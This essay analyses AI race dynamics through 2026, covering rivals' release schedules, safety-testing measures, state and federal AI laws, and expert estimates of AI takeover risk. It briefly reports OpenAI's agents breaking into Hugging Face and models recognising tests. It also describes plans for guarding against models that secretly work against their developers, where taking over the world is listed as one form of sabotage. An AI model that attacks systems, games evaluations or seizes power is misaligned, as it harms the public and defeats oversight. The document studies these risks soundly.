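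Some people at rival companies responded to the events of 2026 by asking for a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. Altman said OpenAI helped shape the wording. Axios links the growing support for a slowdown to Mythos, Anthropic's call in June for a global pause mechanism, and the attack by OpenAI's agents in July.

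The signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". People inside the companies are in a good position to know this, though the belief is also convenient for a company that doesn't want to slow down. Their statement supports the claim that competition makes restraint harder, but it doesn't show whether a careful leader adds more pressure than any other competitor would.

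### Four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic delayed training while Google kept releasing models. When Amodei announced the delay, Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether anyone else would do the same. Because of their timing, Google's releases can't be used to answer that question. Most of the November dates are from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

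| Date | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Google | Gave selected cybersecurity partners Gemini 4 Argon |
| Mid-October | Google | Released Argon widely |
| 26 October | Anthropic | Disclosed its training delay in its prospectus |
| 28 October | Google | Announced Gemini 4 Carbon, at first for selected defenders |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
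| 10 November | Google | Released Carbon widely |
| 12 November | Google | Released Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| 17 November | OpenAI | Released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| 18 November | Google | Released Gemini 4 Neon |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Explained the delay in Amodei's essay |

Google announced Carbon two days after Anthropic filed the prospectus that disclosed its delay, so Google had built the model before it could have read the filing. It had probably also done most of the work on Hydrogen and Neon by then. These releases show that Anthropic's delay didn't immediately slow its rivals, but they don't show that rivals took advantage of it. Any response would appear in the models that rivals train during the delay and release later.

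The number of releases also makes Google look faster than it was, because after a long gap it had largely released one generation of models in several versions. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* describes Neon as a balance between Carbon, for the hardest work, and the faster Hydrogen. Neon replaced Argon after only seven weeks, but Artificial Analysis considered Neon's gain over Carbon small.

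When Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, introduced Carbon, he said that Google's researchers and models were working together "to advance capabilities faster". If so, AI's help with research could explain Google's pace without any reaction to Anthropic. But Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had found no significant overall acceleration of AI research that month, only the automation of some parts of it.

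No company was far ahead. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Carbon scored 59 on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Neon scored 61 and by Google's account was only third. If leads this small provoke racing, almost every major release could do so, whichever company makes it.

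### How to measure safety work against capability

Tracking the ratio of each developer's safety effort to its capability is not a reliable way to find out whether followers neglect safety, because existing capability scores have no natural zero. GPT-4 scored about 126 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a rise of 19%. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the gap between the models would be the same, but the rise would be 92%. If OpenAI had increased its safety staff by 50% between the two releases, its ratio of safety staff to capability would have gone up on the first scale and down on the second.

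It is more useful to ask whether a developer did less or worse safety work after a rival moved ahead. There are several imperfect ways to measure this.

| Measure | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time | 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release | Automated tests are faster, and part of a delay may be commercial |
| Published evaluations | Google's safety report on Argon | Unpublished tests, and the quality of published ones |
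| Share of staff or computing power | Safety's 6% of Anthropic's research computing in a sample week | Whether the work succeeds, and what the company counts as safety |
| Independent ratings | The Future of Life Institute's grades | Most of what companies don't disclose |
| Test results from one model to the next | Google's comparison of Carbon with Argon | Dangers that the developer didn't test for |

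None of these measures a safety margin, which can shrink even while a developer's testing improves.

### Shorter tests and late reports

The most direct evidence of declining care is a reduction in testing time. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models, down from months. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

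Automation could explain some of the change, but probably not all of it. A computer can run thousands of standard questions overnight. People take longer to discover that a model behaves badly in a situation nobody had thought of, and outside testers who get a model for a few days have little time to follow up on a strange result. On the other hand, OpenAI now releases models far more often than it did in 2023, and testers don't have to start over if a new model is similar to the last one.

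Testing times may not have fallen everywhere. Anthropic waited about 114 days before releasing Fable, longer than the tests the Financial Times described, although the two periods don't measure the same thing.

Published safety reports also got worse in the spring of 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits, though it had promised at a summit in Seoul a year earlier to publish such information. A Google spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a card was on its way (Fortune, 2025), but it still hadn't appeared a week later. When Google published one, an expert on AI governance called it "meager" and "worrisome", according to Fortune. Safety experts also criticized Meta's card for Llama 4, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

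Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight to the top of a popular public ranking, so Google's conduct is hard to explain as a follower cutting corners to catch up. The Financial Times named Meta, Google and xAI as the competitors OpenAI was racing, and none of the three had a reputation as the industry's most careful company.

### What Google published next

Since that spring, Google has published much more about safety. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, reports that by July 2025 Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had grown to 17 pages, including eight on the most severe risks and half a page on outside testing. In November, Google published a separate safety report for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four kinds of severe risk, including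 biological weapons and hacking, and includes a first look at whether a model might pursue its own aims.

In October 2026, Argon came with a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. That is almost 14 times as many pages as Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but less than four times as many if we include a separate 45-page paper Google had published on some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's tests. Page counts are also a crude measure, since another developer's 22-page technical report in the same 2025 comparison contained nothing about safety tests.

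Google published more about safety as it fell behind in 2026. We might expect the opposite if followers typically neglected safety. Part of the reason may be legal, since developers now have to disclose some of their safety procedures. A company can satisfy such a law without becoming more careful, and Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a reporting requirement that xAI or Meta would find hard to game.

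Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* also complains that many of the scores in the Argon report were impossible to interpret, and that Google compared Argon with whichever older model made it look better. Google could not rule out that Argon had reached several of the company's danger thresholds. Argon also recognized much more often than earlier models that it was being tested, which makes good results less reassuring. So Google may be doing more safety work, but on models that need more of it.

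Google's figures for Carbon have similar limits. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) relays the company's claims that Carbon made about half as many unsupported statements as Argon, and that alerts about serious unintended behaviour fell by almost 80% during coding work. In a test of hidden malicious instructions, no attacks succeeded against Carbon, compared with 0.7% against Argon. But Franzen notes that Carbon gave false answers more often than Argon on one test of factual knowledge. A more capable model can also do more damage each time it misbehaves, so the danger may have fallen by less than the number of alerts.

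The Future of Life Institute also gives each company an overall safety grade. OpenAI went from D+ in December 2024 to C in July 2025 and C+ in December 2025, while Google DeepMind went from D+ to C− to C. OpenAI's grade rose during the period when it reportedly cut its testing time. The grades cover many things besides testing, including governance and public commitments, and they don't adjust for how capable each company's models have become.

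An overall grade can hide gaps in a developer's tests. In its November 2025 comparison of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic ran its final tests on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is good practice. But Anthropic tested only for biological risks, not chemical ones.

### DeepSeek's V3.2

DeepSeek is the clearest example of a follower with strong models and little visible safety work. In December 2025 it released V3.2, an open-weight model that it described as only slightly behind the best American ones. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety tests in the model's documentation. DeepSeek may have tested the model without publishing the results. It had published some safety tests of R1 in *Nature* three months earlier, so it knows how to run and report them.

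Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, thought DeepSeek's V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but he worried about what would happen when a later model was. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and DeepSeek can't take a model back once people have downloaded it, so it has more reason than a closed developer to test before release.

DeepSeek seems to have put at least some safeguards into its next generation, V4-Pro, although AISI's testers easily got around them. We can infer very little from this about what DeepSeek tested before release.

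V3.2 is evidence that a follower can have a low safety-to-capability ratio, but weaker evidence that a competitor's lead caused it. DeepSeek's original report on R1, in January 2025, had also said little about safety. To show that American leads made things worse, we would need evidence that DeepSeek used to test more, or that it skipped tests to save time. It may have put less weight on these risks all along. The example still matters to the race because, as Hashim points out, apparent negligence in China strengthens the argument for American companies to cut corners too, since dangerous models will exist whatever they do.

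### Other reasons to hurry

The best evidence that a lead caused a rival to speed up would be the rival's internal schedules from before and after it learned of the lead. The code reds come closest, because the companies changed their plans within weeks of a competitor's success. Without such evidence, ordinary growth is easy to mistake for a reaction.

Investment was already pushing companies to build larger models. Axios says about 40% of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, and calls building data centres and other AI infrastructure the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. A company that has ordered its chips years in advance will train bigger models on them whether or not it is ahead of its rivals.

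Fear of Chinese competition also discourages American developers from slowing down. Companies and policymakers worry that Chinese developers would then take the lead, and Chinese open-weight models have been close enough behind to make this plausible. This fear would exist even if Anthropic had never released a frontier model. Amodei shares it, and it is one of his reasons for opposing a full pause.

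The best-known scrambles began when OpenAI alarmed Google in 2022 and when Google alarmed OpenAI in 2025. These cases suggest that any successful competitor can provoke a race. A careful company can provoke one too, but its caution may not add to the pressure on rivals.

### Does a careful company add a racer?

Critics object even if a careful company provokes its rivals no more than any other company would, because Anthropic would still be one more strong competitor in a race that already had too many. In both Gan's model and the Armstrong model, an extra racer usually raises the risk. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said when he left Anthropic in September 2026 that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (quoted in Kim, *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*). That November, Anthropic was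 the first of the three big American developers to release a flagship model.

The usual reply is that the race would go on without Anthropic. Amodei argues that not building the technology would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. The code reds offer some support for the claim that the race would continue, since Google and OpenAI alarmed each other without Anthropic's involvement. But the race could still be slower with fewer strong competitors.

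The disagreement is largely about how likely another company would have been to take the careful company's place. In the three-developer example, which uses invented numbers, the field's risk was about 23% with the careful company at 5% and its two rivals at 10% each. It would be 19% with the rivals alone, and about 27% if a third company as risky as the rivals replaced the careful one. If the rivals behave the same way in all three cases, the careful company lowers the field's expected risk only if the chance of replacement is above 50%.

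Suppose that any strong third competitor makes the other two hurry, so that each has a 13% risk. The field's risk is then about 28% with the careful company and 32% with its replacement, but still 19% with neither. The careful company now lowers the field's expected risk only if the chance that another company would have taken its place is above 71%. That threshold rises as a new competitor makes the others hurry more.

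By late 2026, other companies were willing to take Anthropic's place, but they were some way behind. Meta scored 50 points on Artificial Analysis' index, eight fewer than Anthropic's Opus 5.5. This suggests that if Anthropic had stopped then, OpenAI and Google would have faced a weaker third competitor for a while. The gap is weaker evidence about a world in which Anthropic had never existed, because its researchers, investors and computing power might have gone to Meta, xAI or a company nobody has heard of.

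## Whether being ahead adds influence over norms and laws

A careful company could make the field safer without holding anything back, if other developers copied its practices or lawmakers turned them into rules. Anthropic has had some success at both. But this supports the case for being ahead only if the influence comes from the lead. It could instead come from Anthropic's reputation for taking safety seriously, which it has had since its founding, or from its position as one of the three big American developers by 2026, and a company can have either without being first.

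One way to test whether being ahead adds influence is to compare the practices rivals copied while Anthropic was ahead with those they copied while it wasn't. If rivals copied about as readily either way, the lead probably added little. There are few cases to compare, and in each, rivals also had other reasons to do what Anthropic did.

### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, during OpenAI's long lead with GPT-4. Anthropic was also far smaller than Google.

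OpenAI published a similar document, the Preparedness Framework, that December. It rated models from low to critical on dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and OpenAI promised not to release a model that still rated high after safeguards. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Within eight months, all three companies had adopted the idea of tying safeguards to dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI had done so while it was ahead of Anthropic. Google's decision is a less clear test, because companies had begun to overtake one another often by then.

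Governments also encouraged developers to write these frameworks. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the AI summit it hosted in November 2023. Google published its framework days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to produce one. OpenAI may have started independently, since it said in October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic's policy appeared, that it was working on a similar policy. Anthropic's main contribution was probably a finished example that governments and other companies could point to, and it didn't need a capability lead to provide one.

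### Restricted release

When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations in April 2026, it was clearly ahead in hacking and perhaps narrowly ahead in general ability. OpenAI didn't immediately copy this restriction. Later that month, it publicly released GPT-5.5, which was about as good at hacking as the first Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's two main rivals both restricted their next flagship models in some way. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would limit access to Astra's most powerful hacking tools. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity partners at the end of September, and did much the same with Gemini 4 Carbon a month later. Google released each model widely after about two weeks, whereas Anthropic waited about nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview before it released models of that class generally. Two weeks gives defenders little time to repair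 anything, so Google adopted the practice of restricting early access but kept little of its benefit to defenders.

The danger itself could explain much of this. According to Business Standard, OpenAI said that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing every step. A company with such a model has good reason to restrict it whatever its competitors have done. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019, so Anthropic didn't invent the practice.

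The lead's one contribution was to let Anthropic set an example that a follower couldn't have set. Because Anthropic faced the decision first, its rivals could see that a company could keep its best model off the market for months and go on to complete what the Associated Press called the largest initial public offering on record. Google, a launch partner, also saw the programme from the inside. However, OpenAI would have faced the same decision within weeks, so Anthropic's lead mattered only if OpenAI would have decided differently.

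### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators, from an organization such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. If every developer had such evaluators, each could be more confident that its rivals weren't secretly racing, and restraint requires that confidence in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

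Altman accepted the idea within days and said OpenAI would do the same. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward", but Business Standard reports a matching promise only from Altman.

This pledge spread faster than the frameworks had, at a time when Anthropic and OpenAI were close in capability. Conditions already favored the pledge, though. In July, Hassabis had proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Musk had suggested that competitors review one another's models. Six days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said the industry would have to make safety work keep pace with faster progress or coordinate to slow down. OpenAI was also under pressure because its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

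Amodei made a commitment without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI would have found it awkward to refuse. A company in second place could have made the same offer, and might have embarrassed the leader more, since the leader would have had the most to hide.

The companies have been slower to carry out the pledge. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Anthropic agreed in October to have METR assess its models and safety practices, but Mowshowitz says the access at both companies still falls short of what was promised.

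### How recruiting could spread a practice

Amodei says rivals copy Anthropic mostly because job candidates tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice won them over. He says customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to organize it.

An invented example shows how a lead would help. Suppose 100 people have offers from both Anthropic and a rival. Sixty choose Anthropic, and 15 of them give a particular safety practice as the reason. The rival could win up to 15 more hires by adopting the practice. If Anthropic had weaker models and only 40 people chose it, perhaps ten would give that reason, and the rival could still win up to ten more hires by adopting the practice.

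This matches Mowshowitz's reading of Amodei's essay as conceding that the strategy also works from second place. The 2023 frameworks are an example, since Anthropic was behind when the practice of writing them spread.

A rival might hire more safety researchers or publish a longer report to attract the 15 good people in this example, but it probably wouldn't delay its flagship model by two months for them. Recruiting should therefore spread visible, easy-to-adopt practices much better than it spreads restraint.

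There is little evidence on how strong the effect is. Amodei refers to the practice only as "X", so outsiders can't check which practices spread this way. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may mention a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other company a false impression of how much it matters, but he thinks the results are usually good anyway.

Employees can also put pressure on Anthropic itself. Business Standard reports that Jon Benton left the company shortly before Coxon did, and warned that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". If researchers choose employers by their safety practices, a careful company loses those who decide it isn't careful enough, and that pressure is useful whichever company is ahead.

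### When the example is a bad one

If rivals imitate the leader more than they imitate other companies, they may also imitate its lapses. In the spring of 2025, Google released the top-ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro without its model card, and weeks later OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. OpenAI may not have been following Google, but a company that wanted to publish less could now cite the leader's example.

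Anthropic's retreat from its original scaling policy raises the same problem. OpenAI added its exception for careless competitors six months after Anthropic introduced a similar one. The two companies faced the same competition and could have reached the same conclusion separately, but the original frameworks had also spread roughly this way, with one developer following another. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Any developer that wants to weaken its own promises can now say that the first company to make such a promise has dropped it.

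A law can make a practice harder to abandon, but it can't fully replace a company's willingness to follow the practice. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law, separate from its scaling policy. A developer can put modest promises in the document that the law requires and keep its more ambitious ones in a document it is free to change.

### State laws and the influence of big companies

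Amodei says Anthropic helped pass the three state disclosure laws it supported: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in 2025, and Illinois' SB 315 in early 2026. He says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules could have imposed useless work on developers while missing the real dangers. Disclosure, he argues, would produce the evidence for better laws later.

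California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 was probably the best public model. Anthropic could still tell legislators that a company building frontier models could operate under the rules. Any serious developer could have given that assurance, including one in third place. Amodei's description of Anthropic's role is the company's own account, and it doesn't show whether the bills would have passed without Anthropic's support.

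Utah considered a similar law in 2026, HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House then wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate. An administration's opposition can evidently stop a bill even when other states have passed similar ones.

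Size doesn't guarantee influence either. The technology industry wants a single national standard that would override state laws, a policy called preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a series of defeats for the industry. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In May 2026, the trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

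The industry did better with the White House. In December 2025, the president signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the administration called for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

These cases count against the idea that the biggest companies simply get the laws they want. They fit an explanation based on reputation somewhat better, since Anthropic asked for regulation and several states passed it. But legislators might just find it easier to pass popular rules than to remove them. Anthropic could then look influential because it supported bills that were already likely to pass.

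### Whether Mythos changed minds in Washington

The strongest evidence that a capability lead affects policy is the change in the federal government's approach during 2026. In February, the White House opposed Utah's bill. By June, Amodei was thanking the administration for an executive order that took a small step towards a greater role for government. In July, two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting for developers of the largest models. In September, the president signed an accord with AI companies.

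Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, between the letter about Utah and the executive order. Amodei believes it proved that AI models had become strategically important to countries, and he says many policymakers are more open to acting. If he is right, the leader supplied evidence that no follower could have at the time.

However, the lead may have given governments this evidence only a few weeks early, because GPT-5.5 would soon have provided something similar. By September, they also had evidence from the Hugging Face attack, which was probably more persuasive than any benchmark and was unrelated to Anthropic's lead. A few weeks could still matter, since Amodei thinks governments are already at least a year behind the technology.

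### The White House Accord

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no one can enforce it in court.

In an essay earlier that month, Amodei had proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination within democracies on standards and the pace of progress, and coordination with other countries. He says the Accord advocates steps similar to the first. But the Accord sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model a common rule on speed lowers the risk far more than extra safety work does.

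As with recruiting, the part that spread was the least burdensome for companies. An auditor is a small expense for a company spending billions on computing power. A limit on speed could decide which company wins. It also most needs government help because, according to Amodei, some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

The administration shows little interest in such a limit. Trump has argued for lighter rules because China could catch up, and has warned that strict rules could slow American progress, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei welcomed the Accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

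### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress make such commitments mandatory. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarizes his five principles in detail. The last column of the table lists what Anthropic has done on its own, according to InfoCom and The Straits Times.

| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's own steps |
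|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a developer trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release | Has begun to assess its internal training and use |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with government power to block release, training or internal use | Agreed to outside assessment by METR |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators with employee-like access at every frontier company | Works with such evaluators |
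| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60–90 days before a much more capable model can help to improve later ones | Plans to wait 14 days |
| Pacing | An agency that blocks models above a capability threshold if safety hasn't kept up | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks |

These principles go further than what Amodei asked for in June, when he wanted the government to be able to block the release of a dangerous model, much as an aircraft must pass safety tests before it can carry passengers. They also cover training and internal use, where delaying a release gives no protection. To pace AI development, Amodei prefers blocking unsafe models to limiting how much computing power developers can use.

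Amodei also wants federal law to be a floor, so that states could pass stricter rules. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had begun moving toward this position before his essay. As introduced in July, the bill would have stopped states from adding obligations in the areas it covered, but on 19 November one sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one.

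OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's new essay. In it, Altman and Brockman support continuing to build smarter AI but also limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they offer a starting point for shared safety standards. Two rival companies called for limits within hours of each other, which suggests that the debate has shifted. But this doesn't show that OpenAI was responding to Amodei's essay, because it would have had no time to do so.

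Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) judges Amodei's plan to be more detailed and explicit about limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. It also reports that some safety experts consider the plan too weak to prevent the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, while Amodei opposes a full pause. If lawmakers treat the most safety-focused company's position as the upper limit of reasonable caution, that company's influence could make stronger laws less likely.

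### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a company gets the government to write or apply rules in its favour. For instance, a rule with high fixed costs hurts a small competitor more than a large one. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

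Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replies that Clark and Amodei sincerely believe what they say. They probably do, but that doesn't fully answer the charge, because sincere people can still propose rules that help their company. Albergotti also quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried but thinks the company makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI.

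Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related objection to Amodei's September essay. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei, who is proposing to set the pace, runs the company that is currently ahead. He asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei partly meets this objection in his November essay by asking for binding laws, and Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

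Losing the lead wouldn't end the suspicion. Hot Air reproduces two hostile comments on the November essay, posted on the same day. One says Amodei wants to slow his competitors so that Anthropic stays ahead, and the other says he wants them to wait so that Anthropic can catch up. Sacks also made his accusation when Anthropic wasn't clearly ahead.

The details of the principles give some support to both sides. Amodei rejects letting federal law override stricter state laws and letting compliance shield companies from lawsuits, though a company looking for protection would probably want both. He also proposes a waiting period four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. He says the rules Anthropic supports fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies.

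Hot Air quotes a critic who claims that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress covers any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶, and the critic puts today's frontier models at about 10²⁷. If the critic is right, the legislation would cover companies well behind the frontier.

Even so, the lower threshold would miss some strong followers. By Epoch AI's estimates, it would cover Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not GLM-4.7, which got a higher score. As training becomes more efficient, followers can more easily stay under a threshold based on computing power. This is good for competition but bad for safety, since a model trained with less computing power may be just as dangerous.

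Distrust of Anthropic's position is a bigger problem abroad. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping chips and chip-making equipment from it. A proposal that explicitly aims to keep the United States ahead is unlikely to persuade China. Hot Air reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded to Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and that the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

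Among American companies, a rule that slows everyone equally tends to preserve the existing order. If the leader finishes a model two months before its rival, and each has to wait 75 days before using its model for research, the leader still starts two months earlier. A rule that blocks models until they meet a safety requirement would also preserve the gap if both companies took equally long to meet it. If both could use the same published safety methods, the rival might be ready almost as soon as the leader, and the gap would shrink. If the leader was better at safety and kept its methods to itself, the gap would grow. A careful leader could therefore make its proposals more credible by promising to share the methods its competitors would need to comply.

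## Expert estimates and simulated races

Nobody has yet seen a developer use a lead to make a dangerously capable AI safe, so the only figures for how much safer a lead would make AI are personal judgements. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gave some of the most specific estimates in a reply to Amodei's January essay. He put the overall chance of AI takeover at around 40%. By takeover he means AI systems with aims their developers didn't intend gaining resources by illegitimate means, whether or not many people die. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, which he considered an optimistic case for the company, he thought the chance would be perhaps 20%. With a lead of two or three years, used well for safety, he expected the chance to be substantially lower but gave no number.

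Greenblatt's 40% covers many possible futures, including some in which a careless company is ahead, so part of the difference between 40% and 20% may come from who leads rather than how far ahead they are. To isolate the effect of a three-month lead, we would also need his estimate for a world in which Anthropic is level with its rivals.

Greenblatt worries mainly about speed. He doesn't think today's methods would work on systems far more capable than people, and he believes AI could produce such systems quickly once it automates AI research. Developers could use AI to improve their safety methods along the way. He understands this to be the main hope of the companies that take the problem seriously, but he sees various ways it could fail. He also thinks a lead of two or three years is unlikely. Companies have recently held the lead for less than three months on average, so even his 20%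 case is fairly generous.

### What a careful leader would do with the time

Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes four plans that researchers at the AI Futures Project use to discuss how the world might develop AGI. The plans differ in who slows down and where the extra time comes from.

| Plan | Who tries to make development safe | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China, under an agreement they can verify | Years, possibly decades |
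| B | The US government, without a strong international agreement | A national lead of at least a year |
| C | One or more companies that are somewhat concerned about alignment | A company's lead of 1–12 months |
| D | A handful of employees at a leading company that isn't concerned | Whatever they can get |

Arguing for a careful leader means arguing for Plan C over Plan D. Marsh thinks Plan A is much safer than Plan B, and Plan B much safer than Plans C and D. Under both C and D, Marsh thinks at least one company is extremely likely to rush towards superintelligence it can't control.

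Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who both helped write the AI Futures Project's later scenario AI 2040, have drafted a plan for the leader in Plan C. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* divides it into four phases:

1. The company prepares until AI gives its research staff's work about a threefold boost.
2. It continues to improve its models, guards against models that secretly work against it, and gets as much safety research out of them as it can.
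3. It stops when the models are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety work. It then spends most of its lead trying to make them trustworthy enough to do so.
4. It hands over the management of further development to the models, keeping part of the lead so that they don't have to rush.

With a six-month lead, for instance, the company might pause for five months and keep a one-month lead. It would pause late so that it has the most capable models it can control, both to study and to do the research. By waiting, it risks losing control of its models before it pauses. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some of that risk in exchange for more time later.

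They would change the timing in some cases. If the company couldn't control its models for that long, it should stop earlier. It could also stop earlier if its lead were large enough to leave time for a second pause, which they think is unlikely for a company. If China depended mostly on stolen American models and methods, American developers could slow down early and keep almost all of their lead, because China would slow down with them.

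Some safety work needs far more time than a company is likely to have. Greenblatt and Larsen discuss emulating human brains on computers, so that human minds could work at the speed of AI and check what it does. They guess, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years even with powerful AI and a huge budget. They consider the project almost hopeless under Plan C.

After a successful handover, the leader still has to deal with its competitors. If its alignment method is cheap, the leader can give it away, and competitors will probably use it. If the method is expensive or slows development, competitors in a hurry won't adopt it. The leader would then have to outrun them, persuade governments to restrain them, or sabotage them. The draft lists taking over the world as one possible form of sabotage. A lead therefore helps the field most safely if alignment is cheap. If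 it is expensive, the leader needs either a government's help or a dangerous amount of power over others.

Greenblatt and Larsen also consider letting competitors overtake. The leading company would stop improving its models, put everything into safety research and give the results to whoever ended up ahead. They don't expect a chief executive to agree to this. They suspect that competitors would use the exported methods badly, but warn that a leading company has a selfish reason to believe this. In Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, a hypothetical developer called Magma might also be "willingly overtaken".

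Their draft is more pessimistic than Greenblatt's estimate of a 20% risk at a three-month lead, and the two are hard to reconcile. It describes takeover by misaligned AI as "arguably the most likely outcome" of the plan, even though the plan assumes a responsible leader willing to slow down for several months. Larsen may be more pessimistic than Greenblatt, or they may have had more difficult cases in mind. They call the document a very rough draft, which also suggests that people hold these estimates loosely.

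### A regime of required safety cases

In a worked example from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, risk falls when developers slow down. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible AI takeover, is 75%. Gan's model uses these as its starting figures. If the government required safety cases (reasoned arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use), the risk in the example would fall to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China.

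Under this regime, several outside organizations would have the same access to each company as its employees have. They would estimate how much existential risk the company would create over a coming period, and the government would require the company to keep that risk below a limit. In the example, each of three leading companies could create an average risk of about 1% a month.

Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months have a combined risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. If the slowdown added another year with the same monthly limit, the total would rise to about 60%. To keep the total at 40% over 30 months, the limit would have to be a little under 0.6%. A slower pace therefore makes the field safer only if it reduces the monthly risk enough to offset the extra months.

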